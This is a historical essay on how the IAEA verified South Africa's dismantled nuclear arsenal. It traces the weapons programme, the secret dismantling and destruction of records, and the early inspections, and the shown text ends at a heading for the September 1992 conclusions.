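# Verifying South Africa's dismantled nuclear arsenal

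## South Africa's weapons programme and the treaty it joined

South Africa built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1989, dismantled them in secret, and joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) on 10 July 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state. No other country has built a nuclear arsenal and then destroyed all of it. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the weapons to Parliament only on 24 March 1993. By then, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks what states do with their nuclear material, had been visiting the country for sixteen months. They had to judge whether South Africa had declared all the uranium it was required to, or whether some of its weapons material was still hidden.

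### From mining explosives to a deterrent

South Africa came to nuclear technology through its gold mines, whose ore also contains uranium. In 1950 the United States and Britain agreed to buy that uranium. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program* (Pabian, 1995) recounts that the United States later provided a research reactor called SAFARI-1, enriched fuel to run it, and training for South African scientists. A state body, the Atomic Energy Board, ran the research at Pelindaba, near Pretoria. In 1982 it merged with the state's uranium enrichment company to form the Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC), and "AEC" is commonly used for both the Board and the Corporation.

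South Africa's interest in nuclear explosives began with civil engineering. During the 1960s the United States was promoting peaceful uses of nuclear explosions, and in 1969 South Africa's AEC set up a committee to study their possible uses in South African mining. In March 1971 the minister of mines approved secret research and development on explosive devices. This account comes from the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), for which inspectors drew on official documents, programme records and interviews with leading staff.

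Sources disagree about when the work turned military. The IAEA dates the change to 1974, when Prime Minister John Vorster approved a limited deterrent. De Klerk (1993), in *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*, gives the same year, as does J. W. de Villiers, a chairman of the AEC who probably led the explosives work in the 1970s. Waldo Stumpf, who headed the AEC in the early 1990s, disagreed in a conference paper (Stumpf, 1995). He maintained that Vorster's 1974 approval covered a peaceful explosive and a site to test it, that the official purpose changed only in about 1977, and that a deterrent strategy followed in April 1978. The chronology in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999) includes two other dates. Officials of Armscor, the state arms company, placed the shift in October 1978, shortly after P. W. Botha became prime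 minister, while a 1983 US intelligence report dated the start of a weapons programme to as early as 1973.

The date of the decision to build weapons does not affect the uranium accounting, because South Africa produced its first weapons-usable uranium in January 1978. The test site does not establish the date either, because a peaceful explosive would also have needed testing. But senior people describing their own government's central decision gave dates that differed by four years, which is a reason to be cautious about testimony. The later dates also make the AEC's early work look civilian.

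### The test site in the Kalahari

Work on two test shafts began in 1975 at Vastrap, a site in the Kalahari Desert north of Upington. The cover story was drilling for water, but local farmers knew there was none and called the holes the atom shafts. Soviet satellites photographed the site in the summer of 1977. On 6 August the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told US President Jimmy Carter about it, and American analysts confirmed the report.

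*I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, a chapter on the international pressure on South Africa, traces the next two weeks through diplomatic cables. On 18 August the US ambassador warned the foreign minister, Pik Botha, that a nuclear test would have the most serious consequences for relations. The South Africans denied everything and asked for proof. A day later the US secretary of state offered them photographs, with the coordinates of a drilling rig, an airstrip and a patrol road. Vorster called off the test. South Africa then pledged that it did not intend to develop nuclear explosives, that the site was not meant for testing them, and that no test would take place on its territory. Carter announced the pledges on 23 August. The first two were false. Carter had already written in the margin of a memo that the South Africans could lie about their plans to save face, so long as there was no test.

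South Africa had been about to test a device without its nuclear explosive. The AEC had finished the hardware by mid-1977, before its enrichment plant had produced any suitable uranium, so the August test could only have been a rehearsal. David Albright found this explanation plausible in a 1994 report for the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington. According to Barletta and Ellington, the AEC planned a real test for the following year.

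The exposure stopped the test but not the programme. The United States had already stopped supplying fuel for SAFARI-1, and in June 1977 the IAEA's board had voted to give South Africa's seat to Egypt. The United Nations imposed a binding arms embargo that November, and in 1978 the US Congress barred nuclear exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear plants to inspection. Officials in Pretoria concluded that the punishment was really for apartheid, the country's system of white minority rule, and would continue whether or not they gave up the bomb. Andre Buys, who later chaired Armscor's working group on nuclear strategy, said, "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty."

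### Seven planned, six completed

In July 1979 P. W. Botha approved a plan for seven weapons and assigned Armscor to build them. The AEC remained responsible for enriching uranium and for some of the research. In November 1979 it completed the first device to contain weapons-usable uranium, two months after a US satellite recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic that some took for a South African test. The device was intended for an underground demonstration, and South Africa never converted it into a weapon that an aircraft could carry.

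Armscor built its own plant, the Circle facility, about 15 kilometres from Pelindaba and opened it in May 1981. The plant stood deep inside a vehicle-testing ground, and the sign at the turn-off read "Workshop". The IAEA and Stumpf date its first device to December 1982, but Armscor dates it to April of that year. The engineers then spent more than four years working through strict safety and security tests before producing the first fully qualified weapon in August 1987.

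In September 1985 the government reviewed the programme and limited it to seven devices. It stopped work on plutonium, the other main weapons material, but research on more advanced designs continued. When de Klerk's government halted production in November 1989, six devices were complete and the uranium for a seventh was ready.

Sources put the total at either six or seven. A study by a participant in the inspections from SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, gives seven devices. Albright also writes of seven weapons, evidently including the unfinished one. The main text of the IAEA report lists four more weapons after the August 1987 weapon, which would make seven finished devices. Its appended chronology lists four for the whole period from 1987 to 1989, which makes six. De Klerk's speech and the rest of the IAEA report also give six, and this total fits Albright's more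 detailed account, which lists three more weapons after August 1987.

### A strategy that depended on doubt

South Africa's leaders said they wanted the weapons because they expected no outside help in a war. Portugal had given up Angola and Mozambique in 1975, Cuban troops had arrived in Angola with Soviet backing, and the United States had withdrawn its covert support for South Africa's intervention there. According to Stumpf, the Cuban force eventually reached 50,000.

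The strategy of April 1978 had three phases. In the first, the government would neither confirm nor deny that it had nuclear weapons. If an enemy threatened South African territory, it would move to the second phase and privately tell selected powers, above all the United States, that it had them. If they still did not intervene, it would consider acknowledging the weapons publicly or exploding one underground. The strategy was therefore aimed more at Washington than at Moscow or Havana, since the weapons were meant to force a reluctant United States to help. Botha reportedly expected that once South Africa set one off, "the Yanks will come running". According to Stumpf, the country never went beyond the first phase.

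The plan depended on secrecy because its first phase required outsiders to suspect that South Africa had a weapon without being sure. If they had confirmed that the weapons existed, South Africa would have faced heavier sanctions and lost the option of revealing them in a crisis. The deterrent would also have ended if outsiders had established that there were no weapons. This second risk was also a reason to stay out of the NPT, since its inspectors would have tried to find out. Pik Botha told President Ronald Reagan in May 1981 that signing the treaty would end speculation about a South African bomb, and that this speculation had great psychological value as a deterrent.

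Accounts differ on whether the government would have stopped at a demonstration. De Klerk and the programme's staff insisted that nobody ever meant to use the weapons in war. Many members of the African National Congress (ANC), the liberation movement that came to power in 1994, believed that the apartheid government would have dropped them on black Africans to preserve itself. The hardware is consistent with either intention. Armscor insisted on weapons that a bomber could deliver, which seems to support the ANC members' view, but its officials said that a foreign government would not take a mere test device seriously. Albright, who interviewed many of those involved, thought in 1994 that an outsider could not yet say with full confidence why South Africa had built the weapons.

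Secrecy affected everything the inspectors later had to examine. Only a few ministers knew of the programme, and they knew only what they needed to. Lorries carried uranium scrap between the Circle facility and Pelindaba at night. The US Central Intelligence Agency had pictures of the test site in 1977 but seems never to have learned what the Circle facility was. Foreign intelligence could therefore suggest places to look, but it could not provide an independent history of the programme.

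### Why the uranium sets the limit

The programme's uranium enrichment project had never been wholly secret. Vorster had announced it to Parliament in July 1970 as a peaceful venture, and its pilot plant stood in plain view at Valindaba, next to Pelindaba. But the government hid how much weapons material the plant made, and for whom.

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two forms, or isotopes. About 99.3 per cent is uranium-238 and about 0.7 per cent is the slightly lighter uranium-235, on which the chain reaction in a uranium weapon and in most reactors depends. An enrichment plant gradually separates the two over many stages. The uranium that enters the plant is called the feed. It leaves in two streams: the product, which is richer in uranium-235 than the feed, and the tails, which are poorer. Since the plant creates no uranium-235, every kilogram of it in the feed must end up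 in the product, the tails, or losses and residues.

A tonne of natural uranium contains about 7 kilograms of uranium-235. Even a plant that recovered all of it would produce less than 8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, and real plants leave a good deal of the uranium-235 behind. Making a small amount of weapons material therefore takes a great deal of feed and fills many cylinders with tails.

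Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent uranium-235 is called low-enriched uranium (LEU) and is used mainly as reactor fuel. At 20 per cent or above it is highly enriched uranium (HEU), which can be used in a weapon without further enrichment. The pilot plant made both. It enriched uranium to 80 per cent or more for the weapons programme and to 45 per cent for SAFARI-1 fuel, and for a few months in 1986 it made 3.25 per cent material for test fuel for the Koeberg nuclear power station near Cape Town. A second, much larger plant, the semi-commercial enrichment plant, later made LEU for Koeberg. All the HEU that South Africa produced came from the pilot plant, which simplified the inspectors' task, but they could not calculate how much it had made for weapons from its uranium intake without knowing what else it had produced.

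Albright notes that obtaining HEU or plutonium is the hardest part of building a nuclear weapon, and the South African timetable supports this. The AEC had a complete device in mid-1977 but did not have enough HEU to load one until late 1979. Armscor then completed an average of less than one weapon a year, in step with the enrichment plant's output. Engineers can redraw a design and machine new parts in any competent workshop, but the weapon will not work without HEU. Anyone who can establish how much HEU a country has made, and where it all is, can therefore calculate the maximum number of uranium weapons it can have.

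The IAEA measures such stocks in significant quantities, each the approximate amount of material from which the agency cannot rule out the making of a nuclear explosive. For HEU, this is 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the pilot plant made about 400 kilograms of uranium enriched above 80 per cent in its lifetime. An error of 7 or 8 per cent in reconstructing that production could conceal one significant quantity.

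### What the treaty asked for

The NPT entered into force in 1970. It recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, the countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other country joins as a state without nuclear weapons, promises not to make or acquire any, and accepts IAEA inspections. South Africa had missed the date by more than a decade, so it could not join and keep its arsenal.

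Each of these states signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Safeguards are the agency's inspections, measurements and checks on records. The agreement covers all nuclear material in all peaceful activities in the state's territory or under its control. According to the IAEA's glossary (2022), this includes material the state does not declare. South Africa's agreement took effect on 16 September 1991. On 30 October the government submitted its initial report, an inventory of the nuclear material it held on 30 September. Inspections start from this inventory.

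That inventory contained no reference to the weapons programme, as Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, points out in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. The omission broke no rule. A state's NPT obligations begin the day it joins, and the inventory lists what exists when the safeguards agreement takes effect. Stumpf and de Klerk both argued that a country that had already dismantled its weapons had no duty to mention them, and Albright, who had no stake in the matter, read the treaty the same way.

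Uranium-235, however, decays over hundreds of millions of years, so HEU metal that left the pilot plant in 1985 would have been just as usable in a weapon in 1995. If South Africa still held such metal in September 1991, it had to be in the inventory, whatever its origin. Leaving it out would have been a new violation, even though the metal was produced before accession. Stumpf accepted this, although he thought the treaty did not really concern the past. In a country with a large nuclear industry, inspectors had to examine activities from before accession to be sure that no undeclared material remained from that period.

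A state's declaration is correct if everything it lists is stated accurately, and complete if it leaves out nothing that should be listed. If a state declares ten containers of highly enriched uranium, inspectors can weigh and sample all ten and find every figure exact without discovering an eleventh stored elsewhere. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes a different check for each requirement. For correctness, inspectors verified the declared amounts of uranium and uranium-235 in the listed materials. For completeness, a team of senior staff audited years of plant records and calculated whether the uranium-235 that had gone into the enrichment plants matched what had come out.

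In 1991 the IAEA had much more practice checking that a country's declaration was correct than checking that it was complete. Its inspections had concentrated on declared material at declared sites, and Iraq, an NPT member, had just been found to have run a secret weapons programme despite them. The agency began a general effort to strengthen its checks on completeness only in 1993, but in September 1991 its General Conference, the yearly meeting of member states, had already asked the Director General to verify that South Africa's inventory was complete. Governments had suspected a South African bomb since at least the Kalahari episode, and by late 1992 the ANC was publicly charging that the government might have hidden weapons-grade uranium.

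The participant who wrote the account for SIPRI later judged that tracing the nuclear material was complicated but well within the competence of the agency's accountants. It was harder to show that South Africa had declared all the HEU it had made before 1991. The pilot plant might have made more than the AEC admitted, or Armscor might have returned less than it received, and in either case the inspectors could have checked every item on the list without finding a fault. They also could not search a whole country for an amount of metal that would fit in a cupboard, so they had to rely on whatever records and physical traces remained.

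## The secret dismantling and the destruction of weapons records

The inspectors had only the records and traces that F. W. de Klerk's government had left behind. De Klerk became president in September 1989. That month he told a few ministers and officials that he would free Nelson Mandela, the imprisoned ANC leader, dismantle the nuclear weapons and join the NPT. Stumpf later recalled that nobody debated whether to disarm, only how to do it. A committee of ministers and officials from the AEC, Armscor and the Defence Force reviewed the programme, and in November de Klerk approved the dismantling in principle.

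### Admitting the uranium, denying the weapons

Stumpf wrote that the government decided not to announce the weapons before joining the treaty, and therefore classified the dismantling as top secret. Documents from the time describe a more ambitious plan to deceive the world.

In a memorandum titled *Main Points Arising from Luncheon on 14 November 1989*, Carter (1989), an official in the Department of Foreign Affairs, summarised the AEC's views on joining the treaty. The AEC's main worry was contamination. Its pilot plant had enriched uranium to as much as 95 per cent, and even three years of cleaning would probably leave traces that IAEA inspectors could detect. The AEC therefore suggested that South Africa admit the enrichment but deny that it had made weapons. The AEC would convert the metal from the weapons back into uranium gas, the form used in enrichment plants. *I at Least Want to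 Be Guilty* quotes the memorandum as adding that "some records would have to be destroyed". The work would take twelve to eighteen months.

Three months later, de Villiers (1990) formally proposed the plan in *Phasing Out of the RSA's Nuclear Weapons Capability*, recommending that South Africa dismantle the devices, disguise their manufacture and admit only to producing HEU. According to an official AEC document from the same month, the main objective was to lend credibility to a statement that South Africa had never taken the final step of making weapons. The document mentions five existing devices, while the IAEA counted six. The lower figure may exclude the demonstration device, which no aircraft could carry.

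The AEC thus proposed to tell the truth about the part of the programme that it expected inspectors to detect. This helps explain how the government could declare hundreds of kilograms of HEU in October 1991 without mentioning weapons. It also makes the government's openness about HEU weaker evidence of general honesty than it might seem.

### Taking the weapons apart

Planning for the dismantling began before de Klerk authorised it in writing. On 31 January 1990, General Jannie Geldenhuys, the head of the Defence Force, used the South Africa Defence Force's *Programme for Dismantling of Weapons* (1990) to clarify the procedures for removing weapons from their vaults. The AEC closed the pilot plant the next day. De Klerk's written authorisation, the Republic of South Africa's *Dismantling of Nuclear Weapons* (1990), followed on 26 February. According to the IAEA, it required every device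 to be dismantled and the melted-down nuclear material to be returned to the AEC, in preparation for joining the NPT.

De Klerk also set up a steering committee of senior officials from the AEC, Armscor and the Defence Force, with Stumpf as chairman. The committee had to approve the procedures for dismantling the weapons and decontaminating the buildings, including rules for destroying sensitive components and design information. De Klerk approved the programme in July 1990, and work on the first device started that month.

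At the Circle facility, workers removed the HEU from each device, melted it and cast it into ingots, which they kept in a vault on special shelves that prevented an accidental chain reaction. They sorted the other parts by how much each revealed about the design. They cut up and melted the sensitive parts, or detonated those that contained explosives, and broke some down into raw materials and harmless pieces.

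Armscor began sending the HEU back to the AEC on 14 March 1991. It moved the metal at night, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a website that reproduces Albright's account. Military guards patrolled the road at first, but Armscor withdrew them because they drew attention. The last HEU reached the AEC on the night of 5 to 6 September.

Melting the cores destroyed evidence that might have let an inspector match a core to a particular weapon. An ingot could be identified only by its weight and enrichment level, so checking whether all the cores had come back meant comparing Armscor's figures with the AEC's.

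De Klerk appointed an independent auditor, whom Stumpf describes as an eminent retired academic, to follow the whole process. Such an auditor could catch a mistake or a theft by the staff, but was a much weaker safeguard against deception by the government, which had chosen the auditor and kept the work secret from the IAEA.

### Eight weeks between accession and the last delivery

De Klerk told Parliament that South Africa had dismantled its deterrent before it joined the NPT on 10 July 1991. Stumpf repeated the claim, but his own dates do not fully support it. He wrote that the dismantling was essentially complete towards the end of June, but Armscor still held some of the HEU for eight weeks after South Africa joined the treaty. According to the IAEA report, all the HEU was out of the weapons, melted and back at the AEC by 6 September. The report does not establish whether the last core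 was still intact in July.

A weapon still assembled on 10 July would have broken the treaty's central promise, whereas HEU in ingots only had to be declared once the safeguards agreement took effect on 16 September, ten days after the last delivery. By then Armscor had decontaminated the Circle facility and transferred its equipment for melting and casting HEU to the AEC. The IAEA later concluded that all the HEU had been returned as of 16 September, but it made no such finding for 10 July.

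Some later accounts put these events too early. Although Kelley served on the IAEA team, *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley, 2020) puts the HEU's return to the AEC in early 1991. The FW de Klerk Foundation's *On the 30th anniversary of decision to dismantle nuclear programme* places the dismantling in early 1990, months before work on the first device began. The IAEA's dates deserve more trust because its team wrote within two years of the last delivery and could check Armscor's dismantling data against the AEC's uranium accounts.

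### One week in March 1993

Many accounts also place the destruction of the records in 1990 and 1991. In *1989 in South(ern) Africa*, van Wyk and Möser (2019) used archives and interviews to trace the programme's last years, and they date the destruction of the weapon blueprints to those same two years. They write that the government called the dismantling the Mantel Project and wanted to finish it, and destroy all the programme's documents, before the end of September 1991.

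The IAEA's chronology gives a much later date for de Klerk's order to destroy the programme's documentation, 17 March 1993, and says the work ended on 23 March. On 24 March de Klerk told Parliament about the programme and offered the IAEA full access to the programme's history. Two members of the agency's team first visited the programme's main facilities on 25 March. South Africa had belonged to the NPT for twenty months by then.

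These accounts conflict less than they appear to. The 1991 deadline is evidence of what officials intended, and they may well have destroyed some drawings at the time. But if they had fully met the deadline, there would have been few records left for de Klerk to order destroyed in March 1993. When the IAEA team arrived in April 1993, it still found drawings and photographs revealing enough that it recommended destroying them.

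The IAEA report is also slightly inconsistent. Its chronology lists the destruction as complete on 23 March, but according to its main text, "most of the classified documents" had been destroyed by that date and the work was nearly complete in April. Most likely, much of the weapons archive survived until 17 March 1993 and a small part of it outlasted the announcement. The dates depend on South African sources, but the government is unlikely to have invented a date that embarrassed it by placing the destruction in the week before it promised openness.

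### What the inspectors still had

South Africa destroyed most of the papers on how to design and build the weapons but kept a good part of its records on the HEU. The table summarises what the IAEA reported in 1993.

| Record | Position in 1993 |
|---|---|
| Classified documents on the weapons | Most gone by 23 March |
| Some drawings and photographs | Still there in April |
| "Build-history" log books for the completed weapons and the experimental devices | Survived |
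| Handwritten lists of component systems taken from the deliverable weapons | Survived, but brief |
| Dismantling records for the HEU parts | Survived, in enough detail to compare with the AEC's accounts |
| Records of HEU transfers between the AEC and Armscor, for weapons and for SAFARI-1 fuel | Survived |
| Dismantling of the demonstration device's other components, and of the experimental devices | Nobody had kept records |
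| Natural and depleted uranium supplied to the programme | Nobody had kept records |
| Natural and depleted uranium returned to the AEC afterwards | Summary records only |

The pilot plant's operating records, which the AEC held separately, also survived. Some destroyed or partly destroyed components remained too, and South African officials showed them to members of the team.

The decision to destroy the drawings but keep the transfer records counts somewhat in South Africa's favour, because a government that meant to keep back some HEU would have had more reason to destroy the transfer records. Officials could still have altered these records in the eighteen months between the last delivery and the disclosure. But the inspectors had figures from two organisations, and officials would have had to make both sets agree.

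Officials told the inspectors that there were no records of natural and depleted uranium to destroy, because neither the AEC nor Armscor had kept any. Both had regarded these materials as ordinary metal with little nuclear significance or financial value. That is believable in a country that produced uranium as a by-product of gold. The inspectors could measure how much had come back to the AEC, but they could not calculate a shortfall without knowing how much had gone out.

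The inspectors then recommended that South Africa destroy every remaining component, photograph and drawing that could reveal the weapon's design. They considered a part destroyed if nobody could measure its important dimensions, recognise its function, or restore it faster or more cheaply than designing it afresh. They asked South Africa to keep the remaining archive for three months, in case they had more questions, and then to destroy that too.

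Their advice reduced the risk that the papers would help someone else build a bomb. It also left later investigators dependent on the team's conclusions, and the IAEA has since lost most of its own detailed files from the visits.

### Reasons for destroying and for hiding

Preventing proliferation was one reason for destroying design papers, as the inspectors' own advice shows, but it does not explain everything. In a commentary for ZNetwork, written while Saddam Hussein still ruled Iraq, the archivist Verne Harris argued that officials were using proliferation to justify far too much secrecy. Harris accepted the need to protect technical information, the identities of weapons scientists and the sources of the technology. But explaining when the government decided to build weapons, or whether it feared leaving them to a democratic successor, would not help anyone make a bomb.

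In the 1989 memorandum, the AEC proposed destroying records as part of a plan to deny that the weapons had ever existed. That motive cannot explain the order of March 1993, because de Klerk was about to disclose the weapons. The order is easier to explain as an attempt to control which details inspectors, the public and the next government would learn. Those details certainly included design secrets, but without a list of the papers, it is impossible to tell how much else the government wanted to withhold.

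South African officials have often cited the IAEA's inspections in Iraq to explain the secrecy. The inspections can explain why the government kept to its plan to deny the weapons, but not why it adopted that plan, because the AEC had recommended denial in November 1989 and the IAEA team began its work in Iraq only in May 1991. IAEA teams there had destroyed buildings and equipment worth millions of dollars, and Stumpf said that South Africa feared the same confrontational treatment. Nic von Wielligh, a nuclear scientist who took part in the AEC's meetings with the inspectors, wrote that the heads of the AEC and Armscor worried about "UN cowboys" arriving to blow up their facilities. Kelley confirms that most of the inspectors sent to South Africa in 1993 had come from the Iraq team and that the first meetings were tense. The fear may well have been real when South Africa joined the NPT in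 July 1991.

Domestic politics mainly affected the timing. Van Wyk and Möser write that the government feared the white right wing, which might have treated accession as a sell-out. Robin Möser developed the point in *Disarming Apartheid*, a book based on archives and on interviews with de Klerk and others. Its chapter *South African Movement towards NPT Signature, 1990–1991* (2024) describes how officials reworked their strategy so that de Klerk could defend the signature to opponents at home. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, Stumpf also thought that the country's political strife made it hard to acknowledge the weapons. These pressures explain the delay and silence well, but they explain less well why the government destroyed records in 1993, just before it acknowledged the weapons.

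### The approaching change of government

Historians disagree most about how much the prospect of an ANC government influenced the decision to disarm. Maria Babbage, in *White Elephants*, argues that the government disarmed in order to "tie the hands" of a future ANC government. *I at Least Want to Be Guilty* also counts racist fears of giving nuclear weapons to a Black-majority government among the clearest reasons for disarmament. The documents give this view some support. Carter's memorandum discussed what would follow if the ANC came to power, and van Wyk and Möser cite it as evidence that this prospect made the AEC want to join the NPT quickly. Niel Barnard, who headed the National Intelligence Service, said that keeping the arsenal from the ANC was an important reason for dismantling it. He worried in particular about Mandela's closeness to the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi.

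Others involved remembered it differently. De Klerk never gave the ANC as a reason. Stumpf said he had no impression that de Klerk expected the ANC to act irresponsibly, only that handing over nuclear weapons would have complicated an already difficult transfer of power. MacKinnon (2025), reviewing Möser's book in *Robin E. Möser. Disarming Apartheid*, reports that Möser found no evidence in archives or interviews that fear of an ANC arsenal drove disarmament. That finding is hard to reconcile with the memorandum and Barnard's statement, both of which appear in Möser's article with van Wyk. MacKinnon also faults the book for paying little attention to Black politics and suggests that ANC sources might have added to its account. The evidence indicates that some senior officials wanted to keep the weapons from the ANC, but de Klerk's own motive remains uncertain.

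The approaching handover of power explains the destruction of the records better than it explains the dismantling of the weapons. In March 1993, the election that brought Mandela to power was thirteen months away. Harris points out that the government systematically destroyed sensitive state documents on a huge scale between 1990 and 1994, as the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated apartheid-era abuses, later documented. The nuclear papers were part of this wider destruction. Most of the other files could not have helped anyone make a nuclear weapon, so fear of proliferation cannot explain the whole pattern.

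A new government would also have learned from the records who had helped the old one. For decades the ANC and its allies had accused foreign governments and companies of supplying the nuclear programme. A campaign group based in Oslo named countries it held responsible, including France, West Germany, Israel and the United States (van Wyk and van Wyk, 2020). De Klerk denied in his speech that any foreign government had collaborated. Yet Kelley reports that South Africa barred the 1993 inspectors from investigating foreign suppliers of equipment, materials and expertise, because disclosure could have led to people and companies being prosecuted for breaking sanctions. South Africans sometimes broke this rule in private conversation. No known document gives protecting suppliers as a reason for destroying the records, but the restriction shows that the government still wanted to protect suppliers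 after it had admitted building the weapons.

### Papers kept elsewhere

Some records survived. Carter's memorandum remained in the archives of the Department of Foreign Affairs, and researchers obtained de Klerk's authorisation and de Villiers's proposal. The South African History Archive's *Department of Defence* collection includes files on a project called the Jericho weapons system and on possible Israeli involvement in the nuclear programme.

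The South African History Archive, an independent body in Johannesburg, secured the release of records through a project on the country's nuclear history. Verne Harris, Sello Hatang and Peter Liberman described the project in a 2004 article, as did Chandré Gould in a 2009 book chapter. The South African History Archive (2010) discusses documents including a secret 1975 military agreement between P. W. Botha and Shimon Peres of Israel, which required both sides to conceal its existence. Readers can learn a good deal about policy and foreign ties from such documents, but the documents cannot replace technical records.

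Harris wanted the government to go further and provide a full account of what officials had destroyed and an audit of what was left. The ANC government had also taken over responsibility for keeping the programme's secrets. Officials who had worked on it still considered themselves bound to silence, and researchers who asked for documents were told that most no longer existed.

The loss of the records also affected the new government. In 1995 it faced a book's claim that South Africa had built 24 nuclear devices and that some had gone to Israel or might have reached right-wing extremists. Mandela rejected it. According to South African History Online, he said that people connected with the programme had assured the ANC that everything had been discontinued and dismantled.

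## The first inspections, before the programme was disclosed

When IAEA inspectors arrived in South Africa in November 1991, nobody had told them that the country had built nuclear weapons. Their task came from a resolution that the IAEA (1991) General Conference adopted on 20 September, four days after the safeguards agreement took effect. Member states asked the Director General, Hans Blix, to verify that South Africa's inventory of nuclear installations and material was complete, and to report back within a year. They called "full disclosure" of both essential to the region's peace and security, but their request did not mention weapons. The UN General Assembly supported the request later that year and asked the UN Secretary-General to report on what Blix had done.

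### More than a routine check

Inspectors normally visit the places listed in a state's initial report and measure the material they find there. The General Conference also wanted to know whether South Africa's report had left out any buildings or uranium. To find out, the agency had to reconstruct what the country's plants had done since the mid-1970s, although safeguards agreements require states to keep records for only five years. Stumpf later remarked that such a task is not easy under an ordinary agreement.

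Outsiders had reason to doubt that South Africa would declare everything. On 11 July 1991, the day after it joined the NPT, the CIA's *South Africa* (1991), an item in a daily intelligence briefing, said that the government had probably not yet decided whether to declare all its HEU. It said the government would probably be reluctant to declare any HEU already made into weapon components, and might keep a stockpile of these components. Armscor still held some of the HEU that day, but it returned the last of it in September.

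Demetrius Perricos, a senior IAEA inspector, recalled that the agency also had to answer to the African states, which had a loud voice in the General Conference. He was speaking in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of conversations with former IAEA staff recorded for PNNL, an American government laboratory.

### The records South Africa offered

Ordinary inspectors checked whether the initial report was correct. Blix assigned a separate team of senior staff to check whether it was complete. That team met AEC officials three times in South Africa and twice in Vienna between December 1991 and August 1992.

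Even the check for correctness was harder than usual, according to *Vérification du nucléaire en Afrique du Sud*, by the IAEA officials Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos. South African engineers had designed several of the plants themselves, and the IAEA had never inspected these plants and knew little about how they worked. At a joint seminar, the agency explained its accounting rules and the operators explained their plants. Inspectors found some errors in the initial report. The AEC corrected other figures as it measured material it had previously only estimated, such as uranium recovered from old equipment.

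The AEC wrote a supplementary report for the completeness team on the inventory as of 30 September 1991. It summarised what the enrichment, conversion and fuel plants had produced over the years, transfers between them, and the country's imports of enriched and depleted uranium. The team needed the records behind the summary because the AEC was the organisation under examination. The AEC first offered the operating records of the closed pilot plant. The IAEA wrote in its 1992 report that the team welcomed this offer but did not consider it sufficient. Those records could not show what had happened to the plant's product afterwards.

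The AEC then agreed to provide much more. It gave the team the pilot plant's accounting records and electricity consumption since 1980, operating and accounting records for the semi-commercial plant, and figures for past movements of nuclear material, including imports. It also provided its yearly calculations of "material unaccounted for", the difference between the amount recorded in a plant's books and the amount found in a stocktaking. The team left these calculations out of its evaluation because the AEC had made them mainly for financial control, and plant managers had often been unwilling to stop production for a proper measurement.

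Many of the records went back to the mid-1970s, and the inspectors were lucky that the AEC had kept them so long. There were too many to read in full, so the team checked a random selection for consistency and studied closely the periods when production had risen or fallen. The AEC would not let the records leave the country, but it allowed inspectors to take samples. Perricos and a colleague recalled in the PNNL conversations that forensic specialists from several countries, including some from the FBI, dated the samples and that the results matched the dates on the documents.

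The AEC withheld one set of papers, the shipping documents for uranium it had imported outside IAEA safeguards, to protect the foreign suppliers. The inspectors could compare the AEC's import figures with its other records, but not with these documents.

The team also looked for other ways South Africa might have enriched uranium. The AEC said it had abandoned a centrifuge programme in 1991 to concentrate on laser enrichment. Inspectors saw centrifuge rotors, test stands and the hall intended for a group of 48 machines. The centrifuge work had stopped at every location they visited.

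### Building 5000

Building 5000 stands in a valley on the south-western part of the Pelindaba site, away from the main complex. South Africa had not included it in the initial report. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, the IAEA learned about it from Western intelligence and asked to see it.

South African officials told the team that this had been a general-purpose critical facility, a building where scientists assemble enough nuclear fuel to sustain a chain reaction. They attributed it to the AEC's Reactor Development Group, which had since disbanded, and said the AEC had abandoned it in the early 1980s. Inspectors found the building unoccupied, with only some old equipment and a little radioactive waste inside, which supported the claim that it had been abandoned. They took environmental samples in and around it.

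The explanation was accurate about the type of building and who had run it, but it omitted what the building was for, and "general-purpose" was a misleading description. Scientists had used the building in the late 1970s to test the HEU for the first nuclear device, briefly bringing the material to a chain reaction. Barletta and Ellington include the same test in their chronology. An AEC official later told Albright that nobody had loaded the facility with HEU again, even for civilian experiments.

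### Vastrap

Acting on outside information, the IAEA also asked to visit Vastrap, the Kalahari site where satellites had photographed preparations for a nuclear test in 1977. By 1992 the South African Air Force was using the site as a target range.

The team found a corrugated-metal building about twenty metres wide, with a large concrete ramp on the floor along one side. Officials said the Air Force used the building for storage and as a workshop. The inspectors took samples and reported no evidence that anyone had used or was using the location to test nuclear explosive devices. The IAEA described the visit in its report of 4 September 1992, more than six months before de Klerk disclosed the programme.

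Armscor had built the building to hide one of the two test shafts, though the Air Force may well have kept equipment there by then. In the late 1980s the government had wanted to know how quickly it could carry out an underground test, and Armscor needed to check that the shaft was still usable. Stumpf dates the work to 1987. Pabian places it in September and October 1988, after a ceasefire in Angola, and argues that it was a precaution in case the peace process failed. Technicians pumped water out of the shaft and took it away in containers, because pouring it onto the desert might have alerted foreign intelligence. The military practised target shooting at the same time as cover. When reporters reached the site in 1993, they found fibreglass models of tanks scattered around it.

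The IAEA's finding was accurate, because there is no evidence that South Africa ever exploded a nuclear device there. But the finding was narrow, since samples could have revealed residue from an explosion but not that someone had dug a shaft for one.

Another of the AEC's explanations may have been incomplete. The AEC told the team that it had chosen a site near Mossel Bay, on the Cape coast, for a research reactor but had later dropped the project. Nothing had been built, so the team did not go there. This was probably the Gouriqua project, which Baeckmann and colleagues later described as a programme to develop technology for commercial reactors and possibly to produce plutonium and tritium, both of which have uses in nuclear weapons.

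### The conclusions of September 1992

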